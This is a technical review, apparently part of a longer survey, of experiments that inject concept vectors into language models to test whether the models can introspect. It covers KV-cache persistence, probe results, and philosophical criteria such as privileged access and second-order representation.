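These results strengthen the anomaly view, provided that the detector works position by position. A single score for how unusual the model's whole state is could not identify a sentence. Attention could, because it compares the keys at all positions against one query and gives the most weight to whichever stands out. The decoys also support this version, since models readily confuse strange text with strange activations. But the detector can't simply measure distance, because the effect of a change in the gate heads depends on its direction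 as well as its length, as it does for the evidence carriers in Gemma.

Comparing positions also removes a difficulty Lindsey raised about detection, that the normal activation changes with every prompt. A model choosing among ten sentences can use the nine unaltered ones as a baseline, but a model deciding whether a single sentence was altered must get its baseline from training. That may be why base models can pick out the altered sentence but can't reliably tell whether an injection took place at all.

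## Whether the report draws on a stored state or on steering still in progress

In Lindsey's original test, the experimenter keeps adding the concept vector at every token of the answer. This vector can supply the concept's name by itself, and it also disturbs the token at which the model chooses between "yes" and "no". Several teams have therefore stopped the injection before asking about it. If the answer still depends on the injection, some trace of it must remain in the model.

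### How an injection outlasts the steering

The trace is in the keys and values that attention heads compute at each token. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text can't change them, and the program that runs the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Inside the network, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache.

Suppose an experimenter injects a vector over a set of tokens $S$, which changes the activation at position $s$ in some later layer by $\delta_s$. A head in that layer then stores the key $W_K(h_s+\delta_s)$ and the value $W_V(h_s+\delta_s)$. After the steering stops, the next token $t$ starts with an ordinary activation, but the head adds

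$$\sum_{s\in S} A_{ts}\,W_O W_V\,\delta_s$$

to what it would otherwise have copied. The altered keys also change the weights $A_{ts}$.

In the toy model, injecting bread at strength 2 adds $(6,-2,0)$ to an activation and raises the logit of "bread" by 6. If the steering has stopped and a head that copies activations unchanged gives the injected tokens 10% of its attention, the new token receives $(0.6,-0.2,0)$ and the logit rises by only 0.6. If the next question raises that attention to 50%, the logit rises by 3. The effect of the same stored disturbance can therefore vary widely from one question to another.

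*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) measured how much keys and values each contribute. The experimenters edited the output of one MLP layer just before a model wrote a number, then removed the edit. The first digit was 1 with or without the edit, so the visible text was the same, but the edit still influenced the second digit. Copying only the altered values into the clean run reproduced about 54% of the effect, and copying only the altered keys reproduced about 14%. The remaining third presumably requires both, since nothing else differed between the runs. Zou and colleagues similarly found that new content mattered more than new attention weights in the location task.

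Running the same text through the model again without steering produces a clean cache. Because the text is identical, any difference between the answers from the two caches must come from the stored disturbance.

### vgel's experiments with "cat"

vgel was the first of these researchers to test detection in this way. vgel steered layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed an explanation of the experiment and a preset reply that contained only a pair of brackets. vgel then switched the steering off, asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, and read the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is". The model had written nothing while steered, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

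| Text added to the first message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.25 |
| Explanation of how transformers might introspect | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.00 |
| Same explanation, but wrong about where the injection is | 3.30% | 22.3% | 2.13 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.020% | 4.20% | 5.39 |

vgel concluded that the explanation helped by more than its length, because the filler raised "yes" to only 4.2%. In logits, however, the filler produced the larger shift. The injection covered the whole first message, so a longer message stores the vector at many more tokens, which may be why both long texts had such strong effects. For "cat", the explanation seems mainly to have made the model less certain of "no" to begin with. Its content still mattered, since telling the model the wrong location more than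 halved the shift.

### Nine concepts and 24 prompts

vgel then joined Kulveit's team, which repeated the experiment with nine concepts and 24 prompts. The prompts combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background document. When the prompt described the injection accurately and included no document, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding vgel's explanation, which also contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised these figures to 0.8% and 39.9%. Detection therefore rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

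The explanation worked even when it was false. The team averaged accuracy on injected and normal trials, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 70% when the prompt correctly described an injection and 84% when it falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. The team infers that the model can't tell exactly what they did to it. A third version asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and accuracy ranged from 68% to 84% across the documents, with the highest for meaningless filler.

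The vague question is easier to answer, as Kulveit's team acknowledges. A model can say that a concept seems salient simply because it is salient, without detecting that anyone put it there.

The explanation raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy to 88.6% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%, because Llama then reported an injection on 97% of normal trials.

Answers to the misleading control questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted after the steering had stopped, so a stored disturbance can affect answers unrelated to introspection. Random noise had almost no effect on average, but under one prompt it raised "yes" by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for concepts.

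In one of the original experiments, vgel processed the first message with a copy of the model fine-tuned on insecure code, then switched back to the original model for the question. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.757% to 6.0% while the factual controls stayed near zero, and vgel took this as detection. Kulveit's team repeated the test using questions that have no agreed answer as more sensitive controls. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 11.9 points on these questions but only 0.8 points on the detection question, so the team does not count the result as detection.

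### How much the answer reveals about the concept

To test identification, Kulveit's team gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", and asked for the number of the injected one. They shuffled the list between trials and removed the "no injection" option from the analysis. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept $i$ and the chosen concept $j$:

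$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

The mutual information is zero if the choice is independent of the injected concept, and at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits with nine equally likely concepts. Under the accurate description, the explanation raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, a third of the maximum. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum.

Mutual information doesn't measure how often the model is right. A model that answered "programming" for five of the concepts and "truth" for the other four would score 0.99 bits while naming only two concepts correctly. Qwen's answers were somewhat like this. With a score of 1.05 bits, it gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that concept was injected and 43% on average across all nine. The corresponding figures for "truth" were 95.6% and 32%. "Bread" and "cats" each got less than 1% when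 injected. The average probability of the correct concept was about 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62, two layers before the end, not from the answers the model would have given. They do show that the cache carried information about the concept. A tendency to say "truth" can't explain them, because the answer is a digit and the word's position in the list keeps changing. But an attention head could match a stored trace of the concept with the word "truth" in the list and pass on the number beside it. The model would then choose correctly without representing the trace as something injected.

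The team also found that prompts with a higher probability of "yes" after an injection tended to give more mutual information, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that detection and identification share a mechanism, but the two larger models showed no significant correlation, and detection in Qwen was at chance with the prompt that gave the most mutual information.

### A signal that fades in the last layers

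The logit lens showed no sign of "yes" until about layer 48, several layers after the injected range ended. The gap between injected and normal runs was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the concept's identity followed a similar pattern. Lederman and Mahowald also saw "yes" decline late in much larger models.

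In a post about an earlier version of the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues suggested that Lindsey's 20% success rate may understate the signal inside Claude. The late layers might suppress a correct report because training has taught the model to deny having inner states, because pretraining text rarely depicts an AI that has them, or because the model defaults to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Kulveit's team proposes all three explanations but tests none of them.

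In vgel's plots, "yes" rose in two stages. The first, from about layer 46 to 52, appeared only with strong steering and a long explanation. The second appeared even without an injection, though less strongly. The last two layers suppressed "yes" in every condition, so at least some of what these layers remove is a false "yes", and removing it keeps false positives low.

### A trace that persists without being recognised

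Lederman and Mahowald object that a raised probability for the right concept may show only that the effect of steering persists, not that the model recognises it. Kulveit's team accepts this limit. They think the injected representation persists in the cache, and that later processing uses it to answer the question. They call this a first-order account because it doesn't require the model to represent the injected state as a state of its own, and they say none of their results requires a stronger explanation.

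Stopping the injection rules out some explanations. The vector can't supply the answer's words directly, and there is no disturbance for the model to detect at the token where it answers. If the first turn is preset, the model also can't infer anything from its own strange output. But a stored trace can still push an answer towards "yes", as the misleading questions show, so only the control questions and the noise test count against that explanation. Detection after the injection stops is equally compatible with a detector that responds to anything unusual in the cache. Lederman and Mahowald's result suggests such a detector, since stopping the steering before the answer left detection largely intact but made correct naming much rarer.

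An experiment on choices shows how a stored state can influence an answer without the model treating it as its own. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write short passages about two "zones" with meaningless names. They then processed the finished text again, injecting a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states only over the turns about one zone, and switched it off before asking the model which zone it preferred. They measured preference by the log-odds of choosing the steered zone,

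$$m = \log p_{\text{steered}} - \log p_{\text{other}}$$

and subtracted the value of $m$ from a clean cache of the same text. In five of seven models, a pleasant vector moved the choice towards the steered zone and an unpleasant one moved it away, in proportion to the strength.

The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit. The stored state also changed the model's predictions about which zone someone would choose if they had visited neither. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model represents the state as a property of the zone that bears on anyone's choice, rather than as a record of how the model itself felt there. The concept traces in Qwen's cache could similarly function as properties of the text Qwen has just read.

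### Information that models do not report

Persistence by itself may require very little of a model, since the transformer architecture can carry a trace of an injection to much later tokens before any training. Rubin and colleagues injected random vectors over one sentence in a list of nine, using three transformers with untrained weights. They gave no instructions and asked no question. They then trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activation at a later, unaltered token. With vectors eight times the typical length of an activation, the probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens. Without an injection, it scored about 11%, which is chance.

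A probe on the partly trained OLMo model was almost always right, while the model's own answers were at chance. The probe had learned from 288 labelled trials, whereas the model had no examples and may not yet have been able to use the information or process the question. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model was withholding information.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested two fully trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by injecting a direction that other researchers had linked to pain. The injection was active while the models read 120 neutral tasks and wrote their answers. In a new turn, Ferrara asked whether anything had changed, using three wordings, and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing.

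Steering changes what a model writes, so its answer alone could reveal the injected state to any reader. To control for this, Ferrara asked each question twice about the same transcript, once with the vector added again over the task and answer and once with a clean cache. Only a difference between the two reports could come from the stored state. Ferrara also tested a version of Qwen with an adapter that removes its trained denial of feelings. The three versions produced 52,920 reports under injections of sadness, fear and random directions at four strengths.

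The models named the pain in only one of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In that one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5 32B never named it in 2,880 trials with and without its own adapter. The only significant evidence that the stored state helped a model notice an emotion vector came from Llama at the highest strength, where the stored state added 8 reports of some change in 120 trials.

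Yet the information was present where the models answered. A probe there distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% from the clean caches. After LoRA training on 80 tasks whose text was identical in every condition, the models named the injected state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks.

This training probably didn't uncover an existing ability to report internal states. Ferrara trained further adapters on six directions and tested them on five new ones. They scored perfectly on the trained directions, but at most 6% on the new ones with the wording used in training. For the new directions, the models mostly reported "nothing" or chose the label of a similar trained direction, such as "pain" for sadness.

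Keeping the steering on during the question and answer did not produce better reports. At 0.6 times the typical activation length, about the strength that affected behaviour in earlier work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At 1.5 times the typical length, they often wrote in the voice of the injected state, whatever Ferrara asked. The table gives the share of answers that named pain at the higher strength.

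| | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 7B with adapter | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model describing itself | 37.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Steered model judging a neutral passage by someone else | 38.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Unsteered model judging the steered answers | 24.2% | 25.0% | 79.2% | 20.0% | 15.0% |

As the second row shows, steering made Llama name pain just as often when it described a passage about something else, so its 37.8% does not by itself indicate introspection. In some conditions, models steered toward sadness or fear did name the emotion more often when describing themselves. Qwen 7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and in 7.5% of its judgements of the neutral passage.

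These results conflict with those from Kulveit's team less than they seem to. None of Ferrara's three main wordings includes an argument that models can introspect. Without a document making that argument, Qwen hardly reported injections in the Kulveit team's tests either when the prompt described them accurately. Ferrara also found content-specific traces from Qwen's cache when measuring probabilities instead of choices. At the highest strength, joy, calm, ocean and music raised the probability of their own option more than that of any other option in 15–55% of tasks, compared with 9% expected from random ranking. Pain and sadness left no such trace.

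### Which stored information a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests why some stored states may affect the answer and others don't. Claude names injected concepts mainly through word-linked directions. In the introspection test, the researchers injected these directions only over the user's turn, so Claude had to draw on the cache to answer.

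The idea for the test came from a run without an injection. When the researchers wrote a claim of detection into the model's answer, the model was most likely to name "elephant" as the concept. The Jacobian lens showed "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the question, before the answer began. The researchers then injected 100 different concepts. With "lightning", the model said the word only where the report needed a concept, not earlier in the reply. The model thus used the stored concept only when the question asked for one, although ordinary steering would also have the most effect where the reply needs a concept word.

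In another test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping one item's word-linked direction for another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Swapping only the word-linked part of a full concept vector succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder. When the relevant word-linked directions were also held at their normal values, swapping the remainder had no effect. Information outside these directions apparently has to enter them before the model can name it.

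A model can use information without activating the directions linked to words for it. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the active word-linked directions. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties along those directions didn't move the line break. When the task was to state the length of a line, number words did appear, and the same change shifted the answer from 46 to 65.

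Something similar might explain why Llama did not report pain when Ferrara steered it with the pain vector. When completing sentences ending in "I feel:", it wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never a word for physical pain. The vector may have only a weak link to the word "pain", so the model could carry the state and act on it without having "pain" available as an answer. Measuring how much of the vector lies along word-linked directions would test this directly, but Ferrara did not do so.

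## Whether a simple mechanism rules out introspection

Explaining how a model produces self-reports doesn't show that it isn't introspecting, even if the explanation makes the reports seem less interesting. Some of the proposed mechanisms are very simple, but every ability of a transformer, including translation and arithmetic, comes down to multiplying matrices and applying a few simple nonlinear functions. If such a description ruled out introspection, it would rule out translation too. Human introspection can presumably also be described in terms of neurons that each do something simple.

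Some explanations do discredit a report. When a model describes how it felt while writing a poem, it is most likely imitating people and would have written much the same thing whatever was happening inside it. The description is unreliable because it doesn't depend on the state it describes, and a very complicated mechanism with the same fault would be no better. Judging a mechanism therefore requires asking what the report depends on and how. Researchers disagree about what kind of dependence is enough for introspection.

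### Three standards

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed the most permissive standard. A model introspects, they argue, when it correctly reports one of its own internal states or mechanisms and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They call this definition "lightweight" because it drops two traditional requirements: that nothing outside the mind comes between people and their mental states, and that people know those states in a way nobody else can.

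Comșa and Shanahan applied the definition to two cases with Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process in six steps, which included reading the poem aloud several times. They reject this description as imitation. In the other, they asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program draws the next token, was high or low. The model has no direct access to this setting, but a high temperature makes the text more erratic, so the model can infer the setting from what it has written. They accept a correct answer reached this way as a minimal case of introspection.

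*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects with a thermometer example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes the person, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The answer is correct and has the right cause, but nobody would call it introspection. The paper's own definition requires a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The reason is practical, since there would be little point in asking the model if an outsider could find out just as reliably with no more computation.

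Song and colleagues then tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could report their own temperature. They asked the models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's from its prompt and sentence, and did no better than chance at either.

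Singh and colleagues agree that introspection requires privileged access, but they don't think it is enough. A model that classifies a film review as positive also derives its answer from its internal states, and no one considers this introspection on its representation of sentiment. Singh and colleagues therefore also require second-order computation. The report must come from a representation of something about a first-order representation, for example that someone has manipulated it or that an answer was a guess.

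Singh and colleagues explain the difference using reflection, an idea from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for instance by adding two prices. A reflective program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values, such as their types. Every layer of a transformer uses the model's activations, and the researchers want to know whether any part of the model also describes those activations.

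### The threshold example

To show that accurate reports can't settle this, Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passes a threshold:

$$\lVert h\rVert > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{report an alteration}$$

The toy model with three numbers per activation shows how such a rule would behave with a threshold of 5.

| Case | Activation | Length | Report |
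|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing injected | (0, 2, 1) | 2.2 | None |
| Bread injected at strength 2 | (6, 0, 1) | 6.1 | Alteration |
| Bread injected at strength 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1) | 2.3 | None |
| Prompt urging talk of vinegar | (2, 8, 1) | 8.3 | Alteration |

An experimenter who tried only the first two cases would find the rule reliable. In those cases, its report is true and depends causally on the injection, not on the text. But the rule has no representation of the activation as a state of the system. Singh and colleagues compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms. Calling the bend a representation of temperature explains little unless the rest of the system uses the bend to stand for temperature. The last two cases show that the rule tracks length rather than interventions.

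Real models don't follow this rule. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors, their models reported no more positions than they did without an injection. Zou and colleagues infer that the mechanism responds to what was injected, not only to the presence of an injection. But that doesn't make it second-order, because a threshold on how far the activation points in one direction, $w\cdot h>\tau$, would also respond to some concepts and not others.

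Selectivity may even count against a second-order reading. Singh and colleagues argue that a representation meaning "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many relevant kinds of abnormality. Zou and colleagues' models failed to detect the random directions and responded best to concepts the researchers had selected because they were easy to locate. Such a model could just be detecting certain concepts where they don't belong.

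The threshold example shows that accuracy doesn't establish second-order computation, but not that a mechanism with a threshold lacks it. A genuine second-order representation in a transformer would also consist of numbers, and some later component would respond when those numbers were high enough. If the same feature also made the model hedge or recheck its answer, there would be more reason to say that it represents something about the model's processing. Singh and colleagues would count this as stronger evidence but not as proof. They admit that they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

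### Theories of human introspection

Singh and colleagues take their standard from one family of philosophical theories. *Inner sense* theories, which David Armstrong and William Lycan defended, hold that introspection resembles perception but scans the mind's own states. In David Rosenthal's *higher-order thought* theory, a person has a thought about the state rather than something like a perception of it. Both require a representation of another mental state.

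Other philosophers think self-knowledge is less direct. Peter Carruthers argues that people work out what they think by the same kind of interpretation they use on others. Alex Byrne argues that people often don't look inward at all. On his account, a person can find out whether they believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain.

Psychology gives some support to theories in which human self-reports don't come from a dedicated inner monitor. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often make up accounts of their own minds, and Asher Koriat's work suggests that people who seem to have insight into their own memory may be relying on cues such as how familiar something feels. Neither finding shows that people never introspect, but both make it risky to require an inner monitor in machines on the assumption that humans have one.

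If Carruthers is right, people represent their thoughts *as* thoughts but have no special faculty for inspecting them. They would then meet the requirement about what a report represents but not a requirement for a dedicated mechanism. Singh and colleagues know that the interpretive view is less demanding. They chose the more demanding family of views because they think a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests it, and they don't claim that the researchers they criticise hold such a view. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the word "introspection" implies.

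The theories disagree about how to classify an example in the online essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*. Suppose someone asks how you *would* answer if asked whether Lincoln was the 14th president. You can simply consider whether he was. Byrne holds that people ordinarily come to know their beliefs this way, whereas the essay uses the example to show how little introspection such a task requires. A model could likewise predict its own behaviour by working out its answer and reporting it. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation can involve privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

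None of the three standards requires consciousness. Comșa and Shanahan write of "internal states" rather than "mental states" to avoid implying it, and Zou and colleagues say they study introspection only in a functional sense. The essay describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who correctly guesses what is going on in their own mind without experiencing any of it. It is debatable whether to call that introspection, but the ability could clearly exist without the experience.

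Some theories would connect the two questions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on Rosenthal's theory, introspective access may be enough for conscious experience, but they take no position on whether detecting an injection is the right sort of access. It may well not be, because a model that detects only that something is unusual doesn't have a thought about the particular state the injection produced.

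### The case for counting detection as introspection

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can count as introspection. Using Lindsey's criteria, they treat detecting an internal change as introspective if the model's report depends on the change, the change influences the report inside the network, and the model doesn't simply translate the change into an answer.

For the last condition, Zou and colleagues point out that when they restored the gate heads to normal, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still carried information about the position. A direct route from the disturbance to the position label would have produced the label anyway. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it, a conclusion they call a "functional metacognitive interpretation".

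The result is good evidence against a direct route, but both stages of a two-stage process can be first-order. For example, a spam filter might detect a suspicious word and report it only if a second score is high enough. The filter would control what it reports without representing anything about itself. To support the metacognitive reading, the gate would have to carry information about the disturbance as a change in the model's state, and the patching experiments don't show that it does.

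Lederman and Mahowald also count detection as a kind of introspection, even though they think the models usually don't know what was injected. This is reasonable, since people can feel that something is bothering them before they know what it is. Both helped propose the stricter definition based on privileged access, and they think Lindsey's experiment demonstrates such access. The injected vector isn't in the prompt, so another reader couldn't find it there.

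Hahami and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from models' success at locating injections. They argue that models can "compute meaningful functions over perturbations to their internal states", and that introspection is therefore real, though it depends on the layer. This argument is insufficient by itself, because every layer computes a function of the layers before it, and so also of any perturbation in them. The location task is interesting because the model uses the result to answer a question about the perturbation.

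### The "ouch" objection and the question of whose state it is

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares the injection experiment to asking people whether they feel pain, pinching them and counting "ouch" as a yes. "Ouch" expresses the pain but doesn't depend on a representation of it. Similarly, a concept vector might be an impulse to talk about the concept, and the model might say "yes" because that lets it bring the concept up. In the essay's hypothetical example, a model steered towards tomatoes tells a tomato joke when asked for a joke and names Warhol's soup cans as its favourite painting, but few people would call those answers introspective.

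Lindsey responded by giving the model another way to mention the concept, which hardly changed the results. The essay reports this response and allows that both interpretations could be wrong. Location tasks avoid the problem more cleanly, because answering "sentence 3" doesn't express an impulse to talk about tomatoes. When Victor Godet raised this in the comments, the essay's author agreed that the design avoids many of the worries, but wanted to think more before calling the result introspection.

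The essay also raises an objection that a location task doesn't answer. Models learn mostly from text written by others, so training gives them little reason to connect the word "I" with their own processing. A model continuing a stranger's Reddit post doesn't need to refer to its own states when the stranger writes "when I look inward". Detecting odd combinations of concepts would help the model predict text, but it could attribute the oddness to the writer, whereas introspection would require attributing it to itself.

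Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* makes a philosophical version of this point, arguing that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists from the mental state to the judgement about it. Derek Parfit held that what matters for persistence is a chain of memories, beliefs and desires with the right kind of cause. Zakharova argues that the only link between the steps of a chatbot's conversation is the written record, and that different data centres may process different steps. A written record can be full of introspection even if no one existed to do it, as with a fictional character's diary.

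Zakharova concedes that a subject lasting for a single run through the network might still introspect. Zou and colleagues read the model's answers at the first output token, so their task doesn't require a subject that lasts longer. The claim about the written record is also too strong for experiments in which researchers stop the injection before asking about it, because the stored keys and values carry information that the text doesn't contain. This information may fall far short of what Parfit had in mind, but it links earlier and later steps internally.

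Zakharova's next argument is about mistakes over whose state is being reported. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example that people know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker noticed that someone who knows it this way also can't sensibly think, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model's report of its temperature setting lacks this immunity, because a model that infers the setting from a piece of text could make the same inference from another system's text. Zakharova proposes checking whether models judge their own output better than that of others, and Song and colleagues found that they don't.

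This argument works well against temperature reports, its target, but less well against reports of injections. An injected vector affects the answer only through the activations of the model that answers, so the information can't have come from another system. The model can still misattribute it to one. In Lederman and Mahowald's controls, injection at many layers led Qwen to say that *another* model had received a thought as often as it said this about itself. They attribute those answers to a bias tied to the prompt. If some of them do reflect a real signal, the model has information about its own state but wrongly attributes that state to another model.

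Finally, Zakharova objects that permissive definitions include too much. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behaviour. A smart heating system similarly monitors its thermostats, uses the readings to regulate itself and sends them to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that thermostats have no mental states, but their account doesn't require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so the monitoring could work in exactly the same way whether or not the states are mental.

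The heating system and the threshold rule illustrate much the same point, that monitoring alone is not enough for introspection. Singh and colleagues would also require a representation with the right content, and Zakharova would require a subject. Research on a model's internals could produce evidence for such a representation, but it is much less clear what would count as finding a subject in a network.

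### How the proposed mechanisms fare

The table gives a verdict for each mechanism, on the assumption that it is the whole explanation of the report.

| Mechanism | Causal link to an accurate report | Advantage over an outsider at equal cost | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shift | Only in a literal sense | No | No |
| One constant vector | Depends on which state the report describes | Doubtful for broad habits | Not shown |
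| Anomaly detector | Yes for "something is unusual" | Yes, if the outsider sees only text | Not shown |
| Gate circuit | Yes for "something is unusual" | Yes, if the outsider sees only text | Not shown |
| Reading of a stored state | Yes, if the answer is specific to the question | Yes, if the outsider sees only text | Not shown |

An output shift pushes the model's answers toward "yes" on all questions. The injection causes the "yes" to the detection question, and on injected trials that answer is true, so the report literally meets the lightweight definition. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* warns that such a definition needs to specify the causal process, because deviant processes are easy to invent, and an output shift is a good example of one. Hahami and colleagues expect genuine introspection to change the answer to the detection question and leave the answers to control questions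 nearly unchanged. Because an output shift moves all the answers, an outsider could learn just as much by asking the model whether humans can breathe underwater and measuring how far its answer moved. The model has no advantage over the outsider, and the shift is not specific to its internal state. This mechanism rules out introspection because it lacks that specificity, not because it is simple.

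Whether the model's report "I take risks" has the right cause to count as introspection depends on what it describes. It could describe the constant vector added to the model, or the disposition to gamble, which the vector may produce separately from the report. The essay compares this to a model writing dialogue for Spider-Man. The model's knowledge of the character shapes both his stated values and his reply to the Green Goblin, so the two can agree without introspection. Fine-tuning may similarly change the model's picture of the assistant it plays.

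An outsider can also discover a model's taste for risk by offering it a gamble, which takes about as much effort as asking. The comparison is less clear for finer details. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. For each person, the choices followed five randomly drawn weights that never appeared in the training text. The weights the model reported correlated at 0.54 with those that drove its choices. Each choice reveals at most one bit, so an outsider would have to watch quite a few to estimate five weights. But as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning might have given the model stored knowledge about its preferences. The model could then recall them without monitoring how it makes decisions.

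An anomaly detector gives the model's report a causal basis, but it supports only the weaker claim that something is unusual. The model's claim, "You injected a thought," goes beyond what the detector registers and is false when a strange prompt causes the same signal.

Whether the model has an advantage depends on what the outsider may look at. No amount of computing power would let an outsider find the injection by reading the prompt. But Song and colleagues also consider outsiders who probe a model's internals, and would count a report as introspective if the probe needed a lot of computation. A trained linear probe needs very little. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers in each activation, so one reading takes 5,376 multiplications, while the model itself needs roughly 27 billion for every token. Probes have also read injected states almost perfectly in models that reported them badly or not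 at all. The model may still have an advantage, because researchers trained those probes on labelled injections, which might count as special knowledge, and someone has to run the model to obtain the activations.

Song and colleagues add that one could exclude states that are too "low level", such as the value of a single neuron. This might exclude the unusualness of an activation, but they don't specify which states count as too low level.

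**Gate circuit.** The circuit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is one way to build a detector of unusual activity, so the verdicts on the first two standards stay the same. Its details do matter for second-order computation. Singh and colleagues argue that there is no reason to call a circuit introspective if it doesn't differ significantly from circuits behind ordinary behaviour. Gemma's strongest gate is also active before an emphatic "no" in ordinary text, and some evidence carriers respond to topics such as geology, so these look like general-purpose parts. Together they could still serve as a monitor, but nobody has shown that their combined activity represents a change in the model's own state. Singh and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as a first step towards the kind of mechanistic evidence they want.

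If the model's answer still depends on the injection after the steering has stopped, as it did in the experiments by Kulveit's team, the report is causally linked to a stored state that the visible text doesn't reveal. This link counts towards introspection only if the answer is specific to the question. A stored trace that generally pushes the model towards "yes" would fail for the same reason as any other output shift. Reading a stored state doesn't require second-order computation, since a model also uses stored keys and values to answer any question about an earlier paragraph. To introspect in the strong sense, it would have to distinguish what the paragraph said from what happened to its activations while it was reading.

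## Tests that could separate the explanations

By any of these standards, a self-report counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes. Experimenters usually test this by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. But an intervention rarely changes only that state. Fine-tuning a model to gamble alters many of its weights, and an injected vector affects much of what the later layers compute, so the report may change for a reason unrelated to the state.

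### Two causal diagrams

Two causal explanations fit a successful experiment. In the one researchers hope for, the intervention changes the model's internal state, and that state causes the report to change. In causal bypassing, the intervention also changes the state, but it changes the report by a separate route that doesn't involve the state. The report changes and is true in both cases, so comparing reports with interventions can't distinguish the two explanations.

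Training on gambles, for example, might give a model a preference for risk and, separately, a stored fact that it is risk-seeking. If an unusual prompt later removed the preference, a model reporting the stored fact would still describe itself as risk-seeking, while a report that depended on the preference would change.

In the simplest case, an intervention of strength $I$ produces a state $S=aI$, and the report is $R=bS+cI$. Increasing $I$ by one unit changes the report by $ab+c$, where $ab$ is the effect that passes through the state and $c$ is the effect that bypasses it. An experimenter can measure $c$ by using activation patching to hold $S$ at its normal value while applying the intervention. In the earlier gambling example, erasing the first coordinate stopped the gambling, but the model still said "bold", so $b$ is zero and the intervention's whole effect on the report bypasses the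 disposition to gamble.

Concept injection doesn't allow this test because the state in question is the altered activation, and every route from the injection to the answer starts there. Experimenters instead argue that a concept vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. This supports an introspective explanation of how models detect an injection, but not of how they name the injected concept.

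### A "yes" with another purpose

One critic of this argument imagined a playwright who stands to win $1,000 by working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play about Penfield, who stimulated people's brains and asked what they felt. The playwright has the test subject report an image of an aardvark, so the subject must first say "yes". The playwright sees no aardvark and doesn't care what the character experiences. A concept vector may similarly push the model toward naming the concept, so that the model says "yes" only to lead up to it.

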